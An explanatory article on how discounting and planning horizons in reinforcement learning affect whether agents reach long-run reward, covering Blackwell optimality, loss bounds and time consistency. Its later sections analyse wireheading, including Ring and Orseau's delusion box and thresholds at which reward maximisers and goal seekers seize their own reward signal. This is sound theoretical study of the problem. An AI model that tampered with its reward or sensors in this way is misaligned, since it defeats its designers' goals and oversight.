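# How limited planning horizons affect whether reward-maximising agents track long-run reward

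## Reward, discounting and planning horizons

Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn by trial and error, guided by a numerical signal called reward. Textbooks usually describe such an agent as maximising reward over time, but the length of time it considers can change what it does. The textbook section *Planning Horizon* defines an agent's planning horizon as how far it looks into the future when deciding what to do. Its example is a dog, which comes running when its owner calls because a reward is close, but plausibly does nothing to reach a goal several months away. People can plan further ahead, for example by working now for a holiday next year.

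### The agent and its reward

In the standard model, the agent is whatever makes the decisions, and the environment is everything the agent cannot change at will, which for an animal can include parts of its own body. At each step, the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives one number, the reward. A policy is a rule that maps states to actions, and the agent tries to find a good one. When the chances of each next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, the model is a Markov decision process, or MDP.

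Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in their survey *Reinforcement Learning* (1996), illustrate the interaction between agent and environment with an example. An agent in state 65 takes action 2, receives 7 units of reward and moves to state 15. Later, it takes action 2 in state 65 again, but receives 5 units and moves to state 44. Because the same action in the same state can have different results, the theory uses expected reward. After each action, the agent observes only its immediate reward and new state, not which action would have been best in the long term.

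Reward differs from value, which is the reward an agent can expect to collect from a state onwards if it follows a given policy. Haas illustrates the difference with coffee in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers. Drinking the coffee is rewarding. Grinding the beans almost certainly is not, but it has value because it is a necessary step towards drinking the coffee, and an agent that could not attach value to unrewarding steps would never do it.

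### Adding up the future

To compare policies, researchers reduce each one's stream of rewards to a single score called the return. The simplest return is the sum of rewards over a fixed number of steps. If the interaction never ends, a plain sum cannot rank a policy that earns 2 per step above one that earns 1 per step, because both totals are infinite.

Discounting repairs this. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1, and each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ once more:

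G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ the reward for the next, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35 per cent of its weight, and one fifty steps away keeps about 0.5 per cent. A steady reward of 1 per step has a discounted sum of 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. Researchers often call 1/(1−γ) the agent's effective horizon.

Kaelbling and colleagues list three readings of the discount factor γ: an interest rate, the probability of living another step, or a mathematical trick that keeps the infinite sum of rewards finite. The third matters a good deal in practice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a γ below 1 makes the basic calculation of values a contraction, meaning that each round of updating shrinks the remaining error by a fixed proportion, which gives strong guarantees that the calculation will settle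 on the right answer.

The other way to score an endless stream is to take its average per step:

long-run reward = limit, as n grows without bound, of (1/n) × E[r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁]

E is the expected value. This average gives a reward a thousand steps away the same weight as a reward now. But any finite run of early rewards has no effect on it in the limit, so two policies can tie on long-run reward even if one collects much more reward at the start. A refinement called bias optimality breaks such ties in favour of the policy with the larger early gain.

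For tasks that never end, many researchers regard average reward as the real target and the discounted sum as a convenient substitute. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) calls the discounted objective a "crutch" for such tasks, but also concedes that methods aimed directly at the average lose the contraction property and that few of them exist for deep neural networks. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) trained agents with well-known discounted algorithms and then scored them on average reward. It justifies this partly by a theorem that any policy optimal for the discounted sum is also optimal for the average once γ is close enough to 1, where the threshold depends on the environment.

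### One fork, three answers

Kaelbling and colleagues built a small example in which the best choice depends on how reward is scored. An agent chooses once among three branches, and each state after that offers only one action. The near branch gives a reward of 2 per step after a delay of 2 steps, the middle branch gives 10 per step after a delay of 5, and the far branch gives 11 per step after a delay of 6. Once the rewards start, they continue forever.

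| Branch | Total over five steps | Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | Long-run reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near (2 after 2) | 6 | 16.2 | 2 |
| Middle (10 after 5) | 0 | 59.0 | 10 |
| Far (11 after 6) | 0 | 58.5 | 11 |

Over five steps, the near branch gives a reward of 2 three times and the other two branches give nothing, so the near branch has the highest total. With γ = 0.9, the middle branch is worth 10 × 0.9⁵ ÷ 0.1 and the far branch 11 × 0.9⁶ ÷ 0.1, so the middle branch wins by about 0.6. The far branch has the highest long-run average reward because the average ignores the delays.

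The example also shows that an agent can miss the best option without losing much reward. The agent with γ = 0.9 ends up with 10 per step out of a possible 11, while the agent with the five-step horizon ends up with 2, a loss of 82 per cent.

A little arithmetic gives the points at which the choice flips. The near branch wins for any γ below about 0.585 and the middle branch from there up to 10/11, or about 0.909. Above that the far branch wins, so the discounted agent in the table falls short of the best choice by less than 0.01 in its discount factor. For a plain sum, the middle branch takes over at six steps, ties with the far branch at sixteen and loses from seventeen on. (The survey itself names the middle branch as the winner for a horizon of 1,000 steps. That is a slip: the far branch collects 10,934 over 1,000 steps and the middle branch 9,950.)

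On this fork, a longer horizon only ever moves the agent towards higher long-run reward, but on other forks the agent's choice can switch back as the horizon grows. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two small fork worlds in which γ alone determines the choice. In one, the agent switches from the left branch to the right as γ passes 0.5. In the other, it goes left when γ is very small, right when γ is intermediate, and left again when γ is very large.

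Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two branches, each of which returns it to the fork after three steps. The left branch gives a reward of 4 immediately and 10 two steps later, while the right branch gives 13 after one step. Left has the higher long-run reward, at 14 per round against 13. An agent with a discount factor γ below 0.5 goes left for the immediate 4. Between 0.5 and 0.8 it goes right, because it gives enough weight to the 13 but still discounts the later 10 too heavily. Above 0.8 it goes left again, because the later 10 now has enough weight to make left the better choice. A moderately far-sighted agent can therefore get less long-run reward than a very short-sighted one.

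### Three limits that look alike

"Short horizon" can describe at least three different conditions. An agent may discount later reward, giving it less weight. It may have limited lookahead, so that it cannot work out what later reward its actions will bring. Or its objective may exclude later reward because the episode ends first. All three can produce the same behaviour, but they have different remedies.

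Lookahead is the number of steps an agent simulates before it chooses, regardless of how much weight it gives to rewards beyond those steps. The essay *Value learners & wireheading* notes that programs that play the board game Go cannot search to the end of the game, so they look a moderate distance ahead and estimate how good the resulting position is. If these estimates were exact, a single step of lookahead would be enough for optimal play, according to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021). Real estimates are approximate, and deeper search usually helps, although no theorem guarantees this.

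*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, as combining a neural network's estimates with a tree search that looks ahead. In this account, each level of search multiplies the error in the estimates by the discount factor γ. Ten levels leave about 35 per cent of the original error when γ = 0.9 and about 90 per cent when γ = 0.99, so an agent that gives real weight to the distant future depends much more on good initial estimates.

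The fork shows that lookahead and discounting affect an agent's choice separately. For an agent with γ = 0.95, the near, middle and far branches are worth 36.1, 154.8 and 161.7, so the far branch is best. If the agent simulates five steps and counts nothing after them, it finds rewards only on the near branch and goes there. If it also has an accurate estimate of each path's remaining value at the point where the simulation stops, it chooses the far branch, with the same lookahead and discount factor. An agent with γ = 0.9 takes the middle branch even if it knows every future reward on the far branch, because the middle branch has the higher discounted value at that γ.

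An episode is a bounded stretch of interaction, such as one game or one run through a maze. Rewards that come after it ends don't count for the choices made in it. Mathematically, the end of an episode is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is always zero. If an episode at the fork lasts five steps, the near branch is the correct choice, even for an agent with better foresight or a higher γ. A different choice would be correct only if whoever set the objective changed it.

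Designers sometimes impose such a boundary by accident. They often cut training into fixed-length episodes so that they can reset the environment, even when the task has no time limit. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) identifies a common mistake, treating the cut as a real ending, which teaches the agent to maximise reward only up to the cut. The paper's remedy, partial-episode bootstrapping, adds the discounted estimated value of the last state whenever a time limit rather than the task caused the stop. If episodes at the fork were cut after five steps, that added term would account for all the value of the middle and far branches.

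A five-step horizon can also mean either a fixed deadline or a moving window. With a fixed deadline, the agent plans for five steps, then four, then three, and its policy may change as the end approaches. With a moving window, which engineers call receding-horizon control, the agent always plans as if five steps remained. Suppose a fruit grows by one unit for every step it stays on the tree, and the agent can pick it only once. An agent with a fixed deadline picks it on the last step. An agent with a moving window also plans to pick it on the last step of its window, but the window moves forward with every step, so it never picks the fruit. This agent is time-inconsistent, because its later choices don't carry out its earlier plan even though it has learned nothing new. Discounting with a constant γ over an endless future avoids the problem, because the relative weight of two future dates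 stays the same as they draw nearer.

### Reward maximisers and value learners

The discussion so far assumes that the reward is fixed. An agent with enough influence over its surroundings might also be able to affect the process that produces the reward, and then what it aims for matters as much as how far ahead it plans.

A pure reward maximiser is an agent that aims only to maximise its reward signal, by any means. If it can raise the signal directly, for instance by tampering with a sensor, it succeeds by its own standard. Researchers call taking control of the signal in this way wireheading.

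A value learner is an agent that is uncertain which utility function (a rule for scoring outcomes) it should maximise and treats its experience as evidence about the answer. Dewey (2011) defined such agents in *Learning What to Value* as an alternative to reward maximisers, whose goal of maximising expected reward does not match human goals.

The two designs can even receive the same signal. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, proposed an agent that uses its rewards to learn a utility function, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner would try to accumulate them. Training an agent by reward does not automatically make it a pure reward maximiser. The essay *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* argues that an agent which learns from reward and plans ahead is generally trying to achieve something other than maximising the reward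 signal. The pure reward maximiser is an idealisation, and how closely any real system fits it is an empirical question.

Three questions follow. Do agents with limited horizons still track long-run reward, and how much do they lose when they don't? Do value learners fare better or worse under the same limits, especially when they could interfere with the evidence they learn from? Do short horizons explain why animals and people do not behave as pure reward maximisers?

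That last question is harder to answer for an animal than for an artificial agent, whose reward is defined by a programmer. Haas discusses what the researchers Juechems and Summerfield call the paradox of reward. The taste of an apple reaches the brain as a sensation like any other, and the brain has to assign it a value. An animal that passes up food may be short-sighted, or it may be pursuing an internal reward that the experimenter has not measured.

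## Theorems on how much long-run reward a limited horizon loses

Whether a discounting agent picks the option with the highest long-run reward depends on how long that option takes to start paying and how much better it is than the alternative. Suppose an agent can have r per step from now on, or nothing for L steps and then R per step, where R is larger than r. The immediate option has a discounted value of r/(1−γ). The delayed option has a discounted value of γ^L × R/(1−γ), because each of its rewards comes L steps later. The agent therefore waits only if

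γ^L > r/R

For the middle and far branches of the three-branch fork, L is 1 and r/R is 10/11, which gives the threshold found earlier.

For a delay of 100 steps, the condition gives these requirements:

| Immediate reward as a share of the delayed one | Smallest sufficient γ | Effective horizon, 1/(1−γ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.955 | 22 |
| 50% | 0.9931 | 145 |
| 90% | 0.99895 | 950 |

An agent with an effective horizon of about 22 steps will wait 100 steps for a reward a hundred times larger than the immediate one. If the delayed reward is only slightly larger, the agent needs a far longer horizon to wait for it, but loses little by not waiting. For a discount factor γ and a delay of L steps, the loss is greatest when the immediate reward is just over γ^L times the delayed one. The agent then takes the immediate reward and loses a share of almost 1 − γ^L of the long-run reward, which is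 63 per cent when γ = 0.99 and L = 100.

At the threshold, the two options have the same discounted value, even if their long-run rewards are far apart. An algorithm that only approximates the best discounted value can therefore choose the wrong one even when γ is above the threshold. Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in a small world with a minor reward near the start and a large one further away, where the threshold was about 0.847. When γ was less than a ten-billionth above the threshold, the agent settled for the minor reward in all five training runs. When γ was 0.85, it found the large one in all five, even though the algorithm had a looser error tolerance. The runs took tens of billions of steps or more. Denis designed the world to produce this failure, so the result shows that the failure can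 happen, but not how often real tasks come so close to a tie.

### A high enough γ for each problem, but not for all

In 1962, David Blackwell proved that every decision problem with finitely many states and actions has a policy that is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1. Researchers call such a policy Blackwell optimal. It also achieves the highest possible long-run reward.

*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) gives a short proof that, in a finite problem, some policy is best for every discount factor γ close enough to 1. Under a fixed policy, the value of a state is its immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. This gives one linear equation per state, and the solution for each state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values at a state is also such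 a ratio, so unless the two values are always equal, they are equal at only finitely many values of γ. It is enough to compare policies that assign one fixed action to each state, and a finite problem has finitely many of these. There are therefore finitely many crossings in total, and above the last one before γ = 1, the best policy stays best. On the fork, the last crossing is at γ = 10/11.

*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes that the same argument divides the range of γ into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy. The fork has three segments, one for each branch.

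Grand-Clément and Petrik also point out that earlier work often overlooked ties between policies. Even when a Blackwell-optimal policy is optimal at some γ, other policies may be equally good there, and an algorithm might return one of those instead. They define the Blackwell discount factor as a level above which every discounted-optimal policy is also Blackwell optimal, and prove that every finite problem has one.

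Blackwell optimality is stricter than maximising long-run reward because it also depends on one-off rewards and how soon they come. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this criterion to train language models, treating a reasoning problem as a goal to reach. A Blackwell-optimal policy for such a task has the highest possible chance of reaching the goal and, among policies with that chance, takes the fewest steps to get there.

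No single γ below 1 works for every problem. However close γ is to 1, γ^L shrinks towards zero as the delay L grows, so some delay is long enough to make the agent choose the worse option. Partial knowledge of the problem doesn't help much. Denis considers worlds with a small reward in one place, a large reward in another and nothing in between. A designer who knows the distance and both rewards can calculate a sufficient γ. If the designer knows only two of these three values, then for every γ, some world fits the known facts but makes the agent miss the highest long-run reward.

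The required horizon can also grow exponentially with the number of states, n. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier results on problems that involve chance. In the hardest known cases, Blackwell optimality needs an effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), of the order of 2^(n/3). At that rate, 30 more states multiply the required horizon by about a thousand. The required horizon grows much more slowly when nothing is random and only long-run reward matters. If all rewards are then whole numbers and W is the largest in absolute size, an effective horizon of 8Wn³ is enough. Some such restriction on the rewards is necessary, because if they could be any real numbers, two options might differ by an arbitrarily small amount, and the number of states alone would not limit the required horizon.

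### A bound on the loss when the agent can always recover

An agent may need an enormous horizon to find the very best policy, but it often needs a much shorter one to find a policy that is nearly as good. Let D be the diameter of the environment, the largest expected number of steps needed to get from any state to any other by the quickest route. If D is finite and all rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent that follows the optimal policy for discount factor γ loses at most (1−γ)D of long-run reward per step compared with the best policy.

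The derivation starts from an identity in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019). A policy's long-run reward g equals (1−γ) times its average discounted value over the states it visits, weighted by how often it visits them. If an agent follows the policy for a very long time and stops at a random moment, the expected reward at that moment and at every later step is g, so the expected discounted sum from that moment is g/(1−γ).

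Now apply this to the policy with the highest long-run reward, g\*. Its average discounted value is g\*/(1−γ), so at least one state must have a value that high. The best discounted policy does at least as well from that state. From any other state, the agent could travel there in at most D expected steps. It collects no negative rewards on the way, and the delay multiplies the value by no less than γ^D. (Random travel times don't weaken this, because γ^x is a convex function of x.) So the best discounted policy has a value of at least γ^D × g\*/(1−γ) from every state. Applying the identity once more, this time to the best discounted policy, gives

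long-run reward ≥ γ^D × g\*

The loss is therefore at most (1−γ^D) × g\*. Since g\* is at most 1 and γ^D is at least 1 − (1−γ)D, the loss is also at most (1−γ)D.

For D = 10, the two versions give these limits on the loss, where the most an agent could possibly earn is 1 per step:

| γ | Simple bound, (1−γ)D | Sharper bound, 1−γ^D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.096 |
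| 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.010 |

The simple bound is informative only when the effective horizon is longer than the diameter. It guarantees a loss of at most 0.01 only when the effective horizon is at least a hundred times the diameter. The sharper bound cannot be improved in general. In a corridor of L steps with a reward of 1 at the far end and just over γ^L at the near end, an agent at the near end stays there and loses almost exactly 1 − γ^L.

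Researchers often replace the diameter with a smaller number called the span. The span is the largest advantage in total reward that one starting state has over another under the policy with the highest long-run reward. *REGAL* (2012) proved that the span is never larger than the diameter when rewards lie between 0 and 1. *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Average Reward MDPs* (2023) uses the span to choose a discount factor. If the span is at most H, setting γ = 1 − ε/H keeps the loss to the order of ε.

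However, a learning agent can't reliably measure the span. *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs* (2024) proves this with pairs of four-state problems, where one problem has a span of 1 and the other has an arbitrarily large span. For any given number of samples, some such pair is too similar to tell apart reliably. An agent can estimate the diameter, so a cautious designer may have to use that instead and accept a higher γ than the task needs.

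Irreversible choices can make D infinite, in which case the bound guarantees nothing. Suppose an agent earns 0.6 per step on a farm and can move permanently to a new field, which yields 1 per step for 100 steps and then nothing. With γ = 0.99, the field has a discounted value of 63.4 and the farm 60, so the agent moves and its long-run reward is zero. An agent with γ = 0.999 stays on the farm, but it would move to a field that lasted 1,000 steps. If the agent could leave the field, it would return to the farm once the field was exhausted.

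The derivation only needs a route from every state to the best one, so an agent that moves permanently into the best region loses nothing. Irreversible steps are harmful when they lead into what Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, calls traps, from which an agent cannot recover. Leike considers agents that have to learn how their environment works, and these may enter a trap before they recognise it. His guarantee that a learning agent's total loss grows more slowly than time therefore assumes that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

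### An agent that waits for ever

Discounting can also prevent a mistake that an unlimited horizon would cause. In *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, Hutter (2006) studies this for many kinds of discounting. He measures an agent's horizon by half-weight, the number of steps after which at most half of the total weight on the future remains.

| Discounting | Weight on the reward at step k | Half-weight horizon at step k |
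|---|---|---|
| Geometric | γ^k | ln 2 ÷ ln(1/γ), at every age |
| Quadratic | 1/(k(k+1)) | k |
| Power, with ε > 0 | 1/k^(1+ε) | about (2^(1/ε) − 1) × k |
| Fixed lifetime of m steps | 1 up to step m, then 0 | half the remaining steps |

Geometric discounting, the ordinary kind, uses a constant γ. Its half-weight horizon is 13.5 steps for γ = 0.95 and 69 steps for γ = 0.99, or about 70 per cent of 1/(1−γ). (The introduction of Hutter's paper gives the horizon as ln(1/γ), which wrongly shrinks as γ rises, but the formula in his table is correct.) Under power discounting, a smaller ε makes the agent more far-sighted. With ε = 0.5, the horizon is about three times the agent's age.

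Hutter then describes an agent that can collect only one reward. If it acts at step k, it receives (k−1)/k, which is 0 at the first step, 1/2 at the second, 2/3 at the third, and approaches 1. Without discounting, an agent that lives for m steps should act at the last one, so the best time to act gets later as m increases. An agent with an endless life never acts, so it receives nothing, although it could have received almost 1.

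An agent with a moving window also waits forever, as in the fruit example. If it looks two steps ahead, at step k it can get (k−1)/k by acting now or k/(k+1) by acting at the next step. The second reward is always larger, so the agent always waits, even though the gain from waiting shrinks towards zero.

With a constant γ, the agent does stop waiting. Waiting at step k multiplies the discounted value by γ × k²/(k²−1), so it increases that value only if γ is greater than 1 − 1/k². This threshold is 0.9375 at step 4 and 0.96 at step 5, so an agent with γ = 0.95 waits at step 4, acts at step 5 and receives a reward of 0.8. An agent with γ = 0.999 acts at step 32 and receives about 0.97.

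In this example, the agent that discounts does better than the one that values all future rewards equally. Their long-run reward is the same, however, because a single reward has no effect on it.

### Which agents keep to their plans

The moving-window agent keeps waiting because it never carries out its own plan. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) worked out which kinds of discounting avoid this. At each step, an agent gives a weight to every future date. Its discounting is time consistent if and only if, at each later step, its weights for the remaining dates are the original ones multiplied by a single positive number.

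This condition is sufficient because multiplying every weight by the same number changes no choice. It is also necessary because, if the relative weight of two dates changes as time passes, someone can offer the agent a choice between a reward on each date, sized so that its preference flips.

In most models of discounting, a reward's weight depends only on its delay. Robert Strotz showed in the 1950s that geometric discounting is then the only time-consistent kind. Two dates that are one and two steps away today will be zero and one step away tomorrow, and time consistency requires their relative weight to stay the same. Each extra step of delay must therefore multiply the weight by the same number, γ. A moving window and hyperbolic discounting both break this rule.

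More kinds of discounting are time consistent if the weights can depend on the date. A fixed lifetime is time consistent because the deadline doesn't move. Quadratic discounting is also time consistent if the agent counts steps from the start of its life rather than from the present.

Time consistency alone doesn't ensure high long-run reward. An agent with γ = 0 never changes its plans, because it never considers the future. Slight inconsistency, meanwhile, does little damage. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the resulting loss, judged by the agent's original weights, is at most the total change in the weights from step to step. Rounding errors and ignoring rewards beyond some very distant date are therefore harmless. They add that serious inconsistency seems rare even in game-playing programs that search to a fixed depth, presumably because most games don't reward endless delay.

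An agent that knows it is time-inconsistent can treat its future selves as other players in a game and plan around what they will do. In Lattimore and Hutter's version of the waiting problem, acting at step k pays k/(k+1), and the agent looks two steps ahead. The only two stable arrangements are to act at every odd step or at every even step. Under the second, the agent waits once because it knows its next self will act, and it receives 2/3. Such an arrangement always exists under their assumptions, but there may be several with different rewards. They regard this as another reason to choose a time-consistent discount.

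### Horizons that grow with age

Hutter recommends quadratic discounting because it combines time consistency with a growing horizon. At step 1,000, half of the weight the agent gives to future reward falls on the next 1,000 steps. Nobody has to choose a time scale in advance, and the horizon eventually exceeds any fixed length a task requires. Hutter suggests that people may plan in a similar way, since someone aged k years seldom plans more than about k years ahead.

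The disadvantage is that a young agent is very impatient. If it can collect a single reward, worth (k−1)/k when it acts at step k, a quadratic discounter acts at step 2 and receives only 1/2. The agent also makes its earliest choices with its shortest horizon, which is risky if the environment contains traps.

Hutter's main theorem compares two measures of the same stream of rewards: the average reward from step 1 to step m, as m grows, and the discounted value of the rewards from step k onwards, as k grows. The discounted value is scaled so that a constant reward of 1 has a value of 1. If both measures converge, they have the same limit. This holds in any environment, provided that the rewards are bounded and the discount weights never increase over time.

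The theorem does not imply that an agent maximising discounted value will choose the highest average. If an agent with γ = 0.5 takes the near branch of the fork, its average and discounted value both settle at 2, as the theorem requires, but the far branch has a higher average.

The two limits don't always exist either. If rewards alternate between 1 and 0, the average settles at 0.5, but the discounted value with γ = 0.9 keeps switching between about 0.53 and 0.47. If the agent receives one 1, then two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on, the average still settles at 0.5, but the geometrically discounted value eventually swings almost all the way between 0 and 1, because the runs become much longer than the agent's horizon. The quadratically discounted value settles at 0.5, because its horizon grows too. If each run is twice as long as the last, even the average never settles and keeps swinging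 between 1/3 and 2/3.

Roughly, if the average reward converges, the discounted value also converges, provided the horizon grows at least in proportion to the agent's age. The converse holds if the horizon grows no faster than that. Power discounting, including quadratic discounting, satisfies both conditions.

A growing horizon also helps an agent that has to learn about its options. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines, or arms, whose payouts it may not know. Hutter cites results showing that for any γ below 1, an agent can settle on an inferior arm even if it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximises expected discounted reward.

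Suppose one arm always pays 0.6. A new arm pays either 1 every time or nothing every time, and the agent believes there is a 10 per cent chance that it pays 1. A single pull would show which. For an agent with γ = 0.9, staying with the familiar arm is worth 6. Trying the new one is worth 10 if it is good and 5.4 if it is bad, because the agent then returns to the familiar arm one step later. The expected value of trying is 5.86, so the agent never tries. If the new arm is good, the agent loses 0.4 per step for ever and never finds out, because pulling the familiar arm gives it no evidence about the new one.

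With γ = 0.99, the agent would try the new arm, but not if the arm had only a 1 per cent chance of being good. For any fixed γ, there is some probability below which the agent would not try it. A quadratic discounter that gives the arm a 10 per cent chance of being good tries it at about step 25, once its horizon is long enough. The (1−γ)D bound does not apply here, because it assumes that the agent already knows how its environment works.

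### Whether discounted reward is a proper objective

So far, "the best discounted policy" has meant a policy that is at least as good as every other from every state. Such a policy exists if the agent can choose an action for each state separately. In large problems, agents use function approximation, representing their policy with a neural network or another compact formula. This limits them to some of the possible policies, and Naik and colleagues argue that there may be no best one among these.

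Imagine an agent that alternates between two rooms. Its network can't tell them apart, so it has to do the same thing in both. Pressing a lever pays 1.1 in the first room and nothing in the second. Leaving the lever alone pays nothing in the first room and 1 in the second. With γ = 0.9, the two policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Discounted value from the first room | Discounted value from the second room | Long-run reward |
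|---|---|---|---|
| Always press | 5.79 | 5.21 | 0.55 |
| Never press | 4.74 | 5.26 | 0.50 |

Pressing has a higher discounted value from the first room and a lower one from the second, so discounted value alone doesn't rank the two policies. Long-run reward is a single number for each policy, and it is higher for pressing.

One repair is to average the discounted values over the states, which requires deciding how much weight each state gets. Naik and colleagues reject counting only the states where the agent starts, because in a task that never ends the agent may never return to them. If each state is weighted by how often the agent visits it, the identity behind the (1−γ)D bound shows that the average equals the long-run reward divided by 1−γ, so γ has no effect on the ranking of policies. Letting γ approach 1 also leads to long-run reward as the objective. Naik and colleagues conclude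 that designers should aim directly at long-run reward in continuing tasks.

Discounting might still be useful inside an algorithm whose real target is long-run reward, but common algorithms such as Q-learning don't work that way. They pick the action with the highest discounted value in each state, so the discount factor γ affects which actions they choose. Raising γ is only a partial solution, because how high it must be depends on the environment, which the agent doesn't yet know, and most of these algorithms become unstable as γ approaches 1.

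The argument also limits the (1−γ)D bound, because deriving the bound requires a policy that is best from every state at once, and a network may be unable to represent one. But the argument doesn't show that discounted algorithms perform badly in practice. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) supports the criticism but says these algorithms should still succeed with γ close to 1 when the best action is clearly better than the next best. However, the gap between the two actions can shrink towards zero over long planning horizons, and function approximation may then fail to identify the right one.

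Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, defends a more general form of discounting by deriving it from seven axioms about what a rational agent may prefer. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory. The other three are that actions the agent will never take are irrelevant, that its preferences before and after an action agree, and that the utility of following a plan for longer and longer approaches the utility of following it for ever. Together, the axioms imply that the utility of an action is an immediate reward plus a discounted expected utility of what comes next. The discount factor can vary with the state and the action, and it can exceed 1 at some steps as long as the agent discounts in the long run.

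Pitis gives an example of preferences that satisfy all seven axioms but that no constant γ can reproduce. An agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths, and it can jump down but not climb up. Staying on the low path has a utility of 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. Pitis also assigns utilities to some routes that switch between paths. When he uses a constant γ to calculate the utilities of the low and middle paths from those of the other routes, he gets −30 for the low path and −20 for the middle path, which reverses their order.

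This answers part of the objection. Pitis assigns utilities to combinations of a starting state and a policy, so every policy has a definite rank given a starting state, or a probability for each one. Naik and colleagues had rejected this use of starting states, so the disagreement is partly about whether the beginning of an endless task should matter.

Pitis also shows that, with suitably chosen rewards, an ordinary problem with a constant γ gives the best policy exactly its true utility. A constant γ can therefore be adequate for an agent that finds the best policy. However, the discounted value of an inferior policy can differ from its true utility. An agent whose network cannot represent the best policy must choose among inferior policies, and a constant γ may rank them wrongly.

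## Formal models of agents that can take over their own reward signal

The theorems so far describe agents that can only earn their reward. An agent that can also set its own reward readings may get the most long-run reward by doing so, and its designer may then prefer a horizon short enough that the agent misses this opportunity. Ring and Orseau's 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* studies such agents formally. It offers "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs, and some of the arguments cover only special cases.

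### The delusion box

Their model starts from AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed to idealise general intelligence. AIXI treats every computer program that could generate its observations as a possible environment. Shorter programs start with more weight, and a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth as much. Each new observation eliminates the programs that predicted something else. No computer can run AIXI, but theorists can use it to study what an agent would do with unlimited computing power.

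Ring and Orseau generalise this agent by leaving two functions open. A utility function u gives every possible history a score. A horizon function w(t, k) sets how much weight the agent gives, at time t, to the score at step k. The agent then picks the action with the highest value:

value of an action = sum over observations of (probability × value of the resulting history)

value of a history of length k = w(t, k) × u(history) + value of the best next action

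Different choices of u and w give four agents:

| Agent | Utility | Weight on the future | Uses the delusion box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser | The reward, from 0 to 1 | Equal up to m steps ahead, then zero | Yes |
| Goal seeker | 1 on reaching a goal, once only | Halves with each step | Yes |
| Prediction seeker | 1 for each observation it predicts correctly | Equal up to m steps ahead, then zero | Yes |
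| Knowledge seeker | Higher when it has ruled out more possible environments | Only on the step exactly m ahead | Not consistently |

The delusion box sits between the world and the agent's senses. At each step, the agent outputs an ordinary action and a small program. The world responds to the action with an observation, which includes the reward. The box runs the program on that observation before the agent receives it. The first program passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can replace it with one that sets the reward to 1, the maximum, and leaves the rest alone. Ring and Orseau intend the box to stand for any shortcut of this kind, such as reprogramming the hardware that issues the reward.

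Let P be the probability that the agent gives to the box's existence, and r the average reward per step that it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. If the agent programs the box, it can expect at least P per step, because it gets 1 if the box exists and no less than 0 if it doesn't. If the agent leaves the box alone, it can expect at most P × r + (1−P), which generously assumes that a world without a box would pay 1 at every step. The first amount is larger when

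P > 1/(2−r)

With r = 0.5, the agent uses the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. With r = 0.9 it has less to gain, and the threshold rises to about 91 per cent. These thresholds are upper limits. If the agent still earned its ordinary reward after a failed attempt in a world without a box, any probability above zero would be enough.

The length of the horizon doesn't appear in the formula because P and r are both amounts per step, so a longer horizon multiplies both sides of the comparison by the same total weight. The program changes the very next observation, and using it has no later cost. An agent that counts only its next reward therefore has the same reason to use the box as one that counts the next million rewards.

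A short horizon could still matter earlier, while the agent is finding out whether the box exists. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to believe the box probably exists. As the slot-machine example showed, an agent that discounts steeply may never try an unfamiliar option that would have given more reward.

The more steeply the goal seeker discounts the future, the more attractive the box becomes. Suppose it needs 10 steps to reach its goal in the world, but could program the box to show it a convincing 3-step sequence of observations. Because its weights halve with each step, finishing 7 steps sooner makes the faked sequence worth 2⁷, or 128, times as much as the real one. By Ring and Orseau's argument, it uses the box once P exceeds 1/128, or about 0.8 per cent. If its weights fell by only 1 per cent per step, the threshold would be about 93 per cent.

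The knowledge seeker avoids the box, whatever its horizon, because it maximises knowledge. Invented observations give it no information about the outside world, so it has little to gain from them. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. But an agent that maximises only knowledge does no particular task for anyone, and the value learners defined earlier are a more direct attempt to keep the agent's goal tied to what its designer wants.

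### Slow takeovers and quick ones

Outside the model, taking over a reward signal may take time or have consequences. Three simple arithmetic cases, which are not from Ring and Orseau's paper, show how this makes the planning horizon matter again. In each, the agent earns 0.5 per step from its ordinary task, and the maximum reward is 1.

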